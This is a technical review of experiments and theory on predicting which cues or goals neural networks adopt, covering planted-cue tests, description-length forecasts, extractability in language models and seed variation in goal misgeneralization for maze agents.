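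## Experiments that plant several equally useful cues

Researchers can test ranking more directly by writing the list of candidates themselves. They build a training set in which several known cues all give the right label, train ordinary networks on it, and test them on images where the cues disagree. The cues fit the training data equally well, so fit can't determine which one a network uses. But researchers have to assume coverage, since the network might use something that isn't on the list.

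### The card-sorting test

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, named their version of this experiment after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by an unstated rule. Suppose images vary in three colours and three shapes. The training set contains only three of the nine combinations: red ellipses with label 1, green squares with label 2 and blue triangles with label 3. In a grid with colours as rows and shapes as columns, these lie on the diagonal, so the researchers call this a diagonal training set. A network can label every training example correctly using either colour or shape. Its answer for a red square then shows which cue it uses, since label 1 matches the colour and label 2 matches the shape.

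For $K$ cues with $L$ values each, a network $f$ gets one accuracy score per cue:

$$\text{acc}_k(f) = \frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_K} \Pr[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}) = i_k]$$

Here $X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}$ is an image whose cues take the values $i_1$ to $i_K$. The test uses every combination equally often and counts an answer as right if it matches the value of cue $k$. A network that always follows colour scores 100% on colour and $1/L$ on every other cue, so no network can score 100% on two cues.

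Scimeca and colleagues used simple drawings with four cues (colour, scale, shape and orientation), each with three values. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a small vision transformer, each from ten random initialisations. All three scored close to 100% on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored at chance (33.3%) on the other cues, while ResNet20 also learned scale, shape and orientation somewhat, in that order. On photographs of faces, with two values per cue, ethnicity scored highest, followed by gender and then age. This ranking was the same for all three architectures, and results for most of them varied little between runs.

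In a follow-up with more runs, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained 100 ordinary ResNet-18 networks on each dataset. The same cues ranked first, with all 100 networks scoring highest on colour for the drawings and on ethnicity for the faces. On celebrity portraits, where the two cues were pale skin and an oval face, all 100 scored highest on pale skin. For that network and data, the chance that a run scores highest on a different listed cue is below about 3% (at 95% confidence).

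The four-block collages did not show which cue standard runs would use if their preferred one were removed. The 2021 study tested this with its own cues. When colour varied at random and only the other three cues indicated the label, standard runs used scale, and the remaining two cues kept their order. On the faces, standard runs used gender when ethnicity was removed as a cue.

This makes it possible to check whether diverse sets correctly identify the second-choice cue. The follow-up also trained sets of 100 networks with five different diversity penalties, each computed on two kinds of image. In all ten combinations, the most common alternative to colour was scale and the most common alternative to ethnicity was gender, which are the cues that standard runs use when the winner is unavailable. The counts are small. Only 1 to 13 of the 100 networks moved to scale, and too few moved to shape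 or orientation to rank those two. The original winner remained the most common cue in every set, so the diverse sets ranked the top two cues correctly. But they understated how often standard runs use the winner, whose share on the faces fell as low as 62%, compared with 100% in standard runs.

### Two measures of simplicity that disagree

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order with the volume argument that simple rules occupy more of the weight space. To estimate each cue's complexity, they trained ResNet20s with different numbers of channels and recorded how many parameters the network needed to learn that cue's labels with less than 1% training error. They also estimated the size of each cue's basin of attraction, the region of starting weights from which training leads to a network that follows the cue.

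| Cue | Parameters needed | Rank by basin size | Rank in ResNet20's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Orientation | over 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

Ranking the cues by parameter count gives exactly the order in which ResNet20 used them. A random ranking of four cues would match that order one time in 24. Ranking them by basin size swaps the middle two, so it would have predicted shape as the next cue after colour was removed, but standard runs used scale.

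To measure a basin, the researchers trained a network on all combinations with labels from a single cue, such as shape, so that it followed that cue. They then added a random vector to its weights and retrained it on the diagonal set for 50 epochs (passes through the data). They defined the basin's size as the length of the shortest vector that made the retrained network stop following that cue. Networks that started near a colour solution still followed colour after very large perturbations, while the others gradually moved to colour.

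This is a fairly weak measure of volume. A basin in a space with very many dimensions can be narrow in some directions and wide in others, so a single length is a poor guide to how much space it fills. A very large perturbation also amounts to a fresh start, so colour's measured basin is enormous partly because fresh starts lead to colour.

Other geometric measures also mostly match the cues that networks prefer. Scimeca and colleagues traced a curve of near-zero training loss from a colour-following network to an orientation-following one, and found that networks along most of it followed colour. The loss surface was also flatter around colour solutions than around orientation solutions. On faces, however, it was steepest around gender solutions, although networks relied more on gender than on age. The parameter count matches networks' preferences best, but they computed it only for the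 drawings, so the evidence for it is a single ordering of cues.

### What an untrained network already encodes

Forecasting from an untrained network takes even less compute. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) passed images through networks with random weights and fitted a linear classifier to the upper-layer activations to test how well it could decode each object's colour, shape or texture. In two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

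They then trained networks on images in which two of these cues both gave the label. After training, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape easier than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. The less decodable cue in a pair sometimes became harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

This was a small test, with two pairs of cues, and its outcome was what a decoder could read from the trained network, which may differ from what determined the network's answers. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, show how far representation and use can come apart. They trained a network to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits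 was odd. The network learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in its last hidden layer. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A forecaster should therefore check a ranking based on decodability against behaviour on distinguishing inputs. (Extractability applies the same idea to language models, but starts from a pretrained network instead of a random one.)

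### When the more reliable cue loses

Cues in real data rarely predict the label equally well. Hermann and Lampinen also tested a hard cue that was more predictive than the easy one, this time measuring the networks' behaviour. The inputs were strings of 32 bits. A single linear layer could read the easy cue, while the hard cue required XOR, which a linear layer can't compute. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time. Once the easy cue matched the label 80% of the time, the networks relied more on the easy cue.

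In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data from two hidden numbers, each with a chosen predictivity, and made one more available by multiplying it by a larger factor before embedding both in a 100-dimensional input. Even an ideal classifier uses both cues when they are correlated, so the researchers measured how much more a network relied on the more available cue than the ideal classifier did.

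When the less predictive of two cues was amplified enough, networks relied mainly on it. This bias increased with depth, and it was small in linear networks but much larger in networks with ReLU or tanh, the common nonlinear activation functions. The earlier example, in which a linear classifier followed the larger of two cues, differs because both of its cues were perfect. When the cues are noisy, the loss has a minimum at finite weights, and a linear classifier can reach it by giving the amplified cue a smaller weight.

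For a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule for the trade-off. The network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2$$

where $a$ is a cue's amplification and $\mu$ is the distance from each class's average to the decision boundary, in standard deviations. Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to $\mu \approx 1.28$ and $\mu \approx 1.04$. The less reliable cue therefore takes the lead once its amplification is about 24% larger. The rule gives the direction of the bias but says little about its size, because the two sensitivities differ only from the ninth derivative onwards.

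In images, a cue can be more available simply because it covers more area. A ResNet-18 trained on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square relied too heavily on the circle's colour when the circle covered more pixels, even when that colour was the less reliable cue. On Waterbirds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made networks better at identifying birds on the wrong background.

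*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) supports the basic finding and qualifies it. It uses a theory in which each feature has an eigenvalue $\lambda$ that sets how fast it is learned. The remaining error for that feature shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is training time. If one feature's $\lambda$ is ten times another's, the slower one still has 63% of its error left when the faster one is down to 1%. On image datasets with known shortcuts, the shortcuts predicted the label less well than the intended features but were more closely aligned with the fast-learning directions. The bias towards shortcuts persisted when the researchers controlled the margin, so the tendency towards large margins can't fully explain it.

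In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid textures over small photographs of ten kinds of object. The object always matched the label, and the texture matched it on 75% of the training images. When the two conflicted in the test, the networks followed the texture 74.7% of the time and the object 8.8%. But even networks trained with an uninformative texture identified only 30.5% of the objects in the same test, so they had not learned much about objects.

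The amount of training data probably has a large effect on which cue a network uses. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) used strings of bits as cues, where a cue's value depends on whether a hidden half of the string contains an odd number of ones. Longer strings make a cue less available, and random errors make it less predictive. One cue had 8 bits and matched the label 85% of the time. The other had between 6 and 12 bits and matched it between 50% and 100% of the time. With at least 80,000 training examples, both a plain network and a transformer learned to use the more predictive cue in every combination. Hermann and Lampinen trained their networks on 256 examples, so those networks may have relied on the easy cue partly because they had so little data.

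However, more data isn't always enough. Paren also combined five easy cues, each right 60% of the time, with one perfect but harder cue. With 8,000 examples, both architectures struggled to use the perfect cue once it was 10 or more bits long, unless the easy cues were only 2 bits long. With unlimited fresh examples, the plain network improved, but the transformer often did worse, apparently because it could no longer memorise the data and couldn't find the perfect cue either.

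Availability is therefore most useful for forecasting when the candidates fit equally well, since extra data of the same kind does not favor one over another. When one candidate fits better, a ranking by availability can change with the size of the training set.

### Does the order belong to the cues or to the network?

Later experiments contradict Scimeca and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from their three architectures, that the order depends solely on the nature of the cues. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on image pairs much like those in the digit-and-vehicle task. Networks with the usual ReLU activation again relied on the digit. The researchers then searched for activation functions that would favour one half of the image or the other, and found that changing only this component shifted the networks towards either half.

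The shift was incomplete, and with long enough training the networks returned mainly to the simpler features. The search also used validation images chosen to reward the desired cue. The search shows that an architecture can change the order, but not how much the order varies among commonly used architectures.

Park and colleagues trained networks on digits drawn in textures that matched the label perfectly. When digit and texture conflicted, a small convolutional network followed the texture 90.1% of the time and the digit 3.2% of the time. A small attention-based network followed the texture 40.1% of the time and the digit 48.0%. Two fairly ordinary designs thus favored different cues. Paren also found that transformers are more sensitive than plain networks to a cue's length and less sensitive to its noise, although the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different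 training settings.

The order in which networks encountered cues mattered less by the end of training. Park and colleagues first trained some networks on the object photographs with an uninformative texture, and these networks followed the texture on only 6.8% of conflicting images. After one epoch on data where the texture was highly predictive, they followed it on 82.7%. After 48 epochs, networks followed it on 100%, regardless of their earlier training. This looks like low path dependence, at least for a cue as easy as these textures.

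None of the newer experiments repeats the four-cue test. A follow-up by the same group upheld its colour-first result, but not its claim that the order of cues is independent of the network. A simplicity score, like a diverse set of hypotheses, should therefore come from the architecture and training setup of the planned run.

### What a hand-written list leaves out

The face experiment suggests that a list of candidate cues may be incomplete. The networks classified new faces of the training type with 100% accuracy, but their scores for ethnicity, gender and age were too low for any one of these cues to explain that. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks had found a shortcut that nobody had labelled. For example, if every face with label 1 belongs to a young woman of one ethnicity and every face with label 2 belongs to an older man of another, then hair length, make-up and beards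 also help to predict the label.

A network may also blend the listed cues. One that took a majority vote of the three would classify every training-type face correctly and score 75% on each cue. Checking whether a network gives the same answer to all faces that share an ethnicity, gender and age group could separate these explanations. If it doesn't, something outside the list is affecting its answers. The published averages don't show whether answers vary within these groups.

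The follow-up's result for faces, 100 networks out of 100, is also only weak evidence that the list of cues contains the rule the networks learned. The follow-up assigns each network to whichever listed cue has the highest score, so a network that relied mainly on hair length could still count as an ethnicity network. The result is still strong evidence about the order of the cues within the list.

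Even known cues can be hard to separate. The standard test of shape against texture uses 1,280 images, automatically restyled to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) documents images in which the extracted shape or texture is ambiguous, so an answer counted as following texture may have another cause. Rendered drawings avoid this problem only because someone chose cues that a program can vary independently.

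That choice limits which rules can be candidates. No one would have planted "a few particular pixels of the digit" as a cue, but standard networks used those pixels in the collages. Diversity-seeking training doesn't require anyone to name a cue beforehand, so it can produce rules like this that a hand-written list would leave out.

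## Forecasts made from description length

The planted-cue experiments treat simplicity and fit as separate considerations and provide no way to weigh one against the other. Description length measures both in bits, so researchers can add them for each candidate and check whether standard runs adopt the candidate with the lowest total.

### Adding up the bits

The idea comes from data compression. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of a training set to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender can describe a rule and then send whatever the rule leaves uncertain. For a rule $p$ and $N$ training examples, the expected cost of this two-part code is

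$$\text{cost}(p) = L(p) + N \cdot h(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to state the rule and $h(p)$ is the average number of bits still needed per label. A label to which the rule gives probability $q$ costs $-\log_2 q$ bits, which is 0 for a certainty and 1 for a coin flip. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the rule with the lowest total cost.

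Suppose a proxy rule takes 1,000 bits to state and a further 0.3 bits to encode each label, while the intended rule takes 5,000 bits to state and 0.1 bits per label. With 10,000 examples, the total is 4,000 bits for the proxy and 6,000 for the intended rule; with 40,000 examples, it is 13,000 for the proxy and 9,000 for the intended rule. The intended rule takes 4,000 more bits to state but saves 0.2 bits per example, so its total description is shorter once $N$ exceeds $4{,}000 / 0.2 = 20{,}000$.

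When the flip comes depends heavily on how much better the intended rule fits the data. If the intended rule saved only 0.02 bits per example, the flip would come at 200,000 examples. If the two rules fit equally well, as when two goals earn exactly the same reward in training, the shorter rule would win however much data there was.

### Measuring the length of a learned rule

Nobody writes down the rule that a network learns, and a list of its weights would take far more bits than the rule. Prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential") avoids sending either. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a network and agree on how to train it. Alice has the labels and Bob has only the inputs. Alice sends the first label, using a code based on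 the network's current prediction, and both train their copies on it. They repeat this for every example. Labels that the network already predicts well take few bits to send. At the end, Bob has the same trained network as Alice without receiving any weights.

The early labels cost more than the later ones because the network hasn't yet learned the rule. That extra cost is the estimate of the rule's length:

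$$L(p) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\ell_i - \ell_{\text{final}})$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the number of bits needed to encode label $i$ before the network trains on it, and $\ell_{\text{final}}$ is the average number of bits per label once the network has finished learning. A rule that the network learns from few examples therefore counts as short. If the network guesses at yes-or-no labels for 200 examples and then gets every one right, the rule is about 200 bits long, or about 5,000 bits long if it guesses for 5,000 examples.

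Donoway and colleagues point out that prequential length depends on the training algorithm, the starting model and the order of the examples. This partly answers the objection that any rule is short in a suitably chosen language, because the planned training procedure fixes the language. But it also changes what "simple" means, since a rule that is short on paper can take a network many examples to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes a related adjustment by defining two-part code length for an observer with limited computation. Prequential length measures ease of learning, so a successful forecast can't show whether a network adopts a short rule because it fills more of the weight space or because training reaches it sooner.

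### Digits, colours and watermarks

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) used description length to predict how much training data a network would need to switch from one cue to another. The network was trained to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or at least 5. They coloured the digits red or green, and in some experiments replaced the last column of pixels with a 32-bit watermark.

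In one experiment, the digit always determined the label, while the colour matched the label 75% of the time. Colour is easy to learn but leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, so the theory predicts that networks will rely on colour when data is scarce and on the digit when data is plentiful.

In another case, label noise made the digit only 85% reliable, which leaves about 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label. Colour alone was uninformative because it indicated opposite labels in the two halves of the data. The watermark showed which half an image came from, so a network that memorised all 100 watermarks could combine them with colour to predict every label. The theory predicts that more data will eventually shift networks away from the digit, the intended cue.

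To score a candidate rule, the researchers trained networks on data in which they had shuffled all the features the rule doesn't use. They repeated this with increasingly large training sets and added up the excess loss to estimate the rule's length. They then measured how well the same networks predicted labels on the original data. They also scored half-learned versions of each rule, such as one that picks up only the rough shapes of the digits, because a partial rule can give the shortest total description when data is scarce.

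Separately, the researchers trained ordinary networks on the unshuffled data at many dataset sizes. They then shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. The observed switching point was the dataset size at which shuffling one feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other. Across experiments that varied the reliability of the cues and the number of watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The predictions were also close to the observed values in absolute terms.

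This is a forecast because the candidates' lengths came from networks that had not trained on the unshuffled data. But individual forecasts can have sizeable errors even when the correlation is high across a wide range of dataset sizes. The researchers also tested only small fully connected networks, because each point on a learning curve requires training a new network to convergence. At this scale, making the forecast takes much more computation than the standard run.

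The figure of 0.976 also doesn't cover ties, which have no switching point.

### Gradual switches

If each extra bit of description length halves a rule's probability, the theory implies very sudden switches. In the invented example, the odds would go from ten to one against the intended rule to ten to one in its favour within about 33 examples, when the network has already been trained on 20,000.

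The networks that Marty and colleagues trained switched gradually from one cue to the other, and near the switching point they used both. The theory doesn't predict this mixed use because it assumes that the candidates use entirely separate features. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that when several features each partially predict the label, there may be no dominant feature. A forecaster who thinks training will end near a switch should therefore expect a network that matches neither candidate.

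Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, modelled the blend directly. In one of their tasks, a transformer predicts balls drawn from an urn, and the training data comes from a fixed collection of urns. The network can memorise the urns, or it can estimate the mix of balls from the draws so far, which also works for new urns. The researchers modelled the network's predictions as a weighted average of these two strategies. The log of the odds in favour of memorising is

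$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta h - \Delta K^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the amount of training, $\Delta h$ is how much better memorising fits, and $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is the difference between the two strategies' complexities after raising each to the power $\beta$. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. The exponent $1-\alpha$ makes evidence build up more slowly than in the two-part code.

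The formula matched the transformers' predictions closely, explaining 97% of the variance on average in a linear regression task. However, the researchers chose $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to fit the outputs of transformers they had already trained, so this is a weaker test of forecasting than the one by Marty and colleagues. They also modelled behaviour only on sequences from the training tasks, but the choice of strategy matters most on unfamiliar tasks.

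A similar trade-off applies to reinforcement learning. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, replace bits per label with regret $G$, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. In place of the rule's length they use $\lambda \log n$, where $\lambda$ is a measure of complexity based on the shape of the regret function around a solution and $n$ is the number of episodes. A simple policy gives way to a better but more complex one at the value $n^*$ that satisfies

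$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}$$

where $\delta\lambda$ and $\delta G$ are the differences in complexity and regret. If the two policies earn the same reward, $\delta G$ is zero and the simple policy's lead keeps growing with more data.

A test of the theory used a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is often in the top-left corner of a grid. During training, the agents typically drifted up and left at first, then headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs, the average complexity estimates for these three stages were 28, 126 and 329.

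The theory predicts this order. The example involves goals as well as cues, since an agent whose training stopped at the middle stage would seek the corner. Agents do learn to seek the corner when the cheese is always there during training. But the researchers measured complexity on policies that training had already produced, and they describe the exact relationship between their theory and gradient training as an open problem.

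### Extractability in pretrained language models

Pretraining gives some rules a short description length before training on a new task begins. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether this predicts which cue a language model will use after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). They measured each cue's extractability by the prequential code length of training the model to detect it.

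One of their tasks was to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The intended cue was agreement between the verb and its subject, and the proxy cue was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both cues. Changing "wound" to "wounds" breaks the agreement but keeps the singular noun before the verb, so the new sentence is a counterexample to the proxy.

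The researchers built 20 such pairs of cues. They started with 2,000 sentences that contained both cues or neither, then introduced counterexamples at rates of up to 50%. For each pair, they recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model performed almost perfectly on the test.

They compared this share with the ratio of the proxy's description length to the intended cue's. A ratio above 1 means the intended cue is easier to extract. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, so models generally needed fewer counterexamples when the intended cue was relatively easy to extract. When the ratio was high, the models followed the intended cue even without counterexamples. Both cues fit the training data perfectly in that case, so the result is evidence about how models break ties.

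The strength of the relationship depends on the outcome measure. When Lovering and colleagues used average test performance instead of the share of counterexamples, the correlation strengthened to 0.73 for GPT-2 and weakened to 0.57 for T5. They also note that they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to use a cue. One could test this by using extra training to make a cue easier to extract, then checking whether the model uses it more.

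### The same test with reinforcement learning

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with GPT-2 and reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. GPT-2 continued the opening words of film reviews, and another model scored how positive the text was. GPT-2 earned a reward for positive text when the prompt contained the intended cue and for negative text when it did not. The relative description length ranged from 0.19 to 5.64 in their main set of six tasks, four of which are shown in the table.

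| Intended cue | Proxy cue | Relative description length | Share of counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | None |

Without counterexamples, the average reward on prompts that separated the two cues rose with the ratio, as the theory predicts. The order of the middle two tasks is uncertain, because their ratios differ by only 0.08 and each has a standard deviation of 0.05. The contrasts are clearest in the two tasks that involve counting spaces, which the researchers designed to make one cue practically impossible to extract.

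Two choices limit how widely the result applies. First, the researchers discarded runs that failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither cue, on the grounds that training had not found a good policy. This is reasonable, since developers also discard failed runs, but it means the result covers only successful runs. Second, each task had only one pair of cues, whereas a real task might have dozens.

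A high reward on the counterexamples also doesn't show that the model learned the intended rule. Cruz and colleagues tested prompts that contained only the intended cue, a combination that never appeared in training. More counterexamples improved the reward on these prompts in the rating task but generally not in the others. The model may have learned a separate response to each kind of prompt it had seen. In the hardest space-counting task, a high share of counterexamples even lowered the reward on prompts with both cues. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. A forecast comparing only the intended cue and the proxy could not have predicted this third rule.

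### Scoring rules by their outputs

*What They Do When in Doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) compares rules that fit the training data equally well. One training set contained a single example, in which a string of 40 a's became a string of 40 b's. A network could learn to write one b for every a, or to write 40 b's whatever the input. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained each type of network from 100 seeds and tested it on strings of other lengths. All 100 LSTMs without attention (an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time) learned to write one b for every a, while over 90% of the convolutional networks and transformers learned to write 40 b's.

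To score a rule, they wrote down the outputs it would give on the new inputs and measured the prequential cost of these outputs for a network that had first trained on the original example. For the LSTMs without attention, counting cost 0.01 nats and always writing 40 b's cost 97.51. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

Small changes to the training data could change the preferred rule. When the data mapped 10 a's to 20 b's, 95% of these LSTMs learned to add ten, but when it mapped 20 a's to 40 b's, 94% learned to double. The rule with the shortest description also changed from adding ten to doubling. Throughout the main results, whenever any seeds followed a candidate rule perfectly, more seeds followed the one with the shortest description than any other.

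Description length predicted the order of the rules' frequencies more reliably than the size of the differences between them. For LSTMs with attention trained on a mapping from 10 a's to 20 b's, the description lengths were 13.7 nats for adding, 18.2 for doubling and 26.4 for a fixed output, and the shares of seeds that adopted each rule were 40%, 28% and 18%. Converting the description lengths directly into probabilities would make adding about 87 times as likely as doubling.

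This looks like the best evidence for ranking tied candidates, but the score partly measures the outcome it is meant to predict. The network that encodes the first new output has trained only on the original data, so it is a standard run. A score near zero mostly means that standard runs already give that rule's answers. The experiment therefore shows that description length summarises a network's tendencies well, but not that it can forecast them.

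### Could a diverse set supply the candidates?

The methods of Marty, Lovering and Cruz require the forecaster to know the competing features and to produce data in which they vary separately. Anyone with such data could test the standard model on it after training. The forecast is therefore most useful before an expensive training run, and only if cheaper models can provide the scores.

There is some evidence that description lengths measured on a small network can predict the behaviour of a larger one. Cruz and colleagues lacked the hardware to compute description lengths for a larger version of GPT-2, so they used those from the small version, which still correlated with the larger model's behaviour. Kharitonov and Chaabouni varied the size of their networks and the amount of dropout (randomly switching off units during training), and the preferred rule changed in only 3 of 136 settings.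 But Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider transformers penalise complexity less, so a switching point measured on a small network may be wrong for a large one.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni's score can be computed from a model's outputs without knowing which features the model uses, so it could in principle rank the members of a diverse set. A forecaster would collect unlabelled inputs on which the members disagree, label them separately with each member's answers, and measure the description length of each set of answers in bits. None of these studies tried this with a diverse set, and it would work only if several assumptions held.

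The list of hypotheses would need to include the standard run's rule, because comparing description lengths only ranks the hypotheses on the list, even if the right one is missing. In the plane example, a list of only the x-rule and the y-rule leaves out the diagonal, and those two rules have the same length by symmetry.

The score would also have to reflect a member's rule more than its random mistakes. If a member breaks its own rule on a random 5% of inputs, those mistakes add about 0.29 bits per label, or nearly 2,900 bits over 10,000 labels, which could easily reverse a ranking. A diversity penalty may make this worse by pushing members towards odd answers that no standard run would give. Researchers could check for this problem by scoring several members that appear to follow the same rule and seeing whether their description lengths are similar.

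Finally, the ranking would have to predict something that a few small standard runs do not. These runs take less compute than calculating prequential lengths for a long list of hypotheses, and they show directly which rule training favours at that scale. Description length would have an advantage if it could predict a switch in the favoured rule that occurs only with more data than the small runs use. To test that, researchers would need to use a diverse set of hypotheses to predict how much data causes the switch, then train standard models with less data than that and with more.

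Candidates could also come from the training data. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that identifies shortcuts in text classifiers and tests whether trained models rely on them. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it found several measures of word overlap that models used in every run, and three patterns that BERT exploited but a second architecture did not. Researchers can vary word overlap directly, so they could compute its description length with the existing methods. This is much harder for a goal such as seeking reward, because in training the reward comes from doing the task, and no simple shuffle separates the two.

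## Repeated reinforcement learning runs with different seeds

Small standard runs show which goal training favours, but different runs may end up with different goals. If 60% of otherwise identical runs pursue goal A and 40% pursue goal B, a forecaster who always names A will be right 60% of the time. A score calculated from the task, the architecture or a list of candidates can't predict a run's goal more accurately, because these are the same in every run, so it can give at most a probability for each goal.

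### The yellow-line maze

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then placed it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there. They concluded that the agent had generalised by colour rather than shape, and reported that the behaviour was consistent across seeds.

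*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found a flaw in this test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. This erased the line in about half of the mazes but the gem in only about a fifth, so the agent may often have gone for the gem because it couldn't see the line.

They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and had matching pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents. In most conditions they trained 100 agents, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes.

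They also measured competence, since an agent that moves at random has no real goal. Trained agents reached an object in about 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it.

Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, and a few had no preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then had the same agents choose between the yellow gem and a green line. Many preferred the line, but others still preferred the gem. Repeating the original test with more seeds would have shown little of this variation, because most agents behave alike when the line is red.

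### Red or green, not colour or shape

The explanation lies in how the agent receives colour. Each picture arrives as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so on a black background an agent can find a yellow line using either of those two channels. The choice of channel determines what it can see in the test:

| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
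|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that uses only the green channel can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and appears to follow colour. When choosing between the gem and a green line, it sees two equally bright objects that differ only in shape, and if it goes to the line, it appears to follow shape. The same rule, "go to the line-shaped object in the green channel", produces both results.

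Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels. Agents that preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variance in the second ($R^2 = 0.56$).

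That leaves 44% unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had apparently learned something about both colour and shape. In a further experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the goal. They expected all the agents to generalise in the same way, but when the choice was between a yellow line and a red gem, these agents also split about evenly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek can't explain this, though they suggest elsewhere that these agents may treat green lines as walls. If so, a yellow line would look partly like the goal and partly like a wall, and the seed might determine which resemblance matters more.

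A forecaster who listed only "colour" and "shape" would therefore have missed the most important cue. People describe objects by colour and shape, so the list seems complete to someone who hasn't looked at the agent's input.

A diversity method might have found the channels without anyone thinking of them. The gradient penalty used on the collages might have separated the red grid from the green one, or it might have produced a series of models that use different pixels of the line, as happened with the digits. DivDis would have needed unlabelled mazes in which red and green appear separately. Ramanauskas and Şimşek didn't train a diverse set, so the maze provides no evidence of which would happen.

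### Goals that appear once in 500 runs

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another performed worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

If a goal appears with probability $p$ in each run, the chance that $n$ runs all miss it is

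$$(1-p)^n$$

If a goal appears in 1 of every 500 runs, the chance that it appears in none of 100 pilot runs is $0.998^{100} \approx 0.82$. A forecaster would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Seeing a goal in only one agent also gives a poor estimate of how common the goal is. If one agent in 512 has it, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90 (at 95% confidence).

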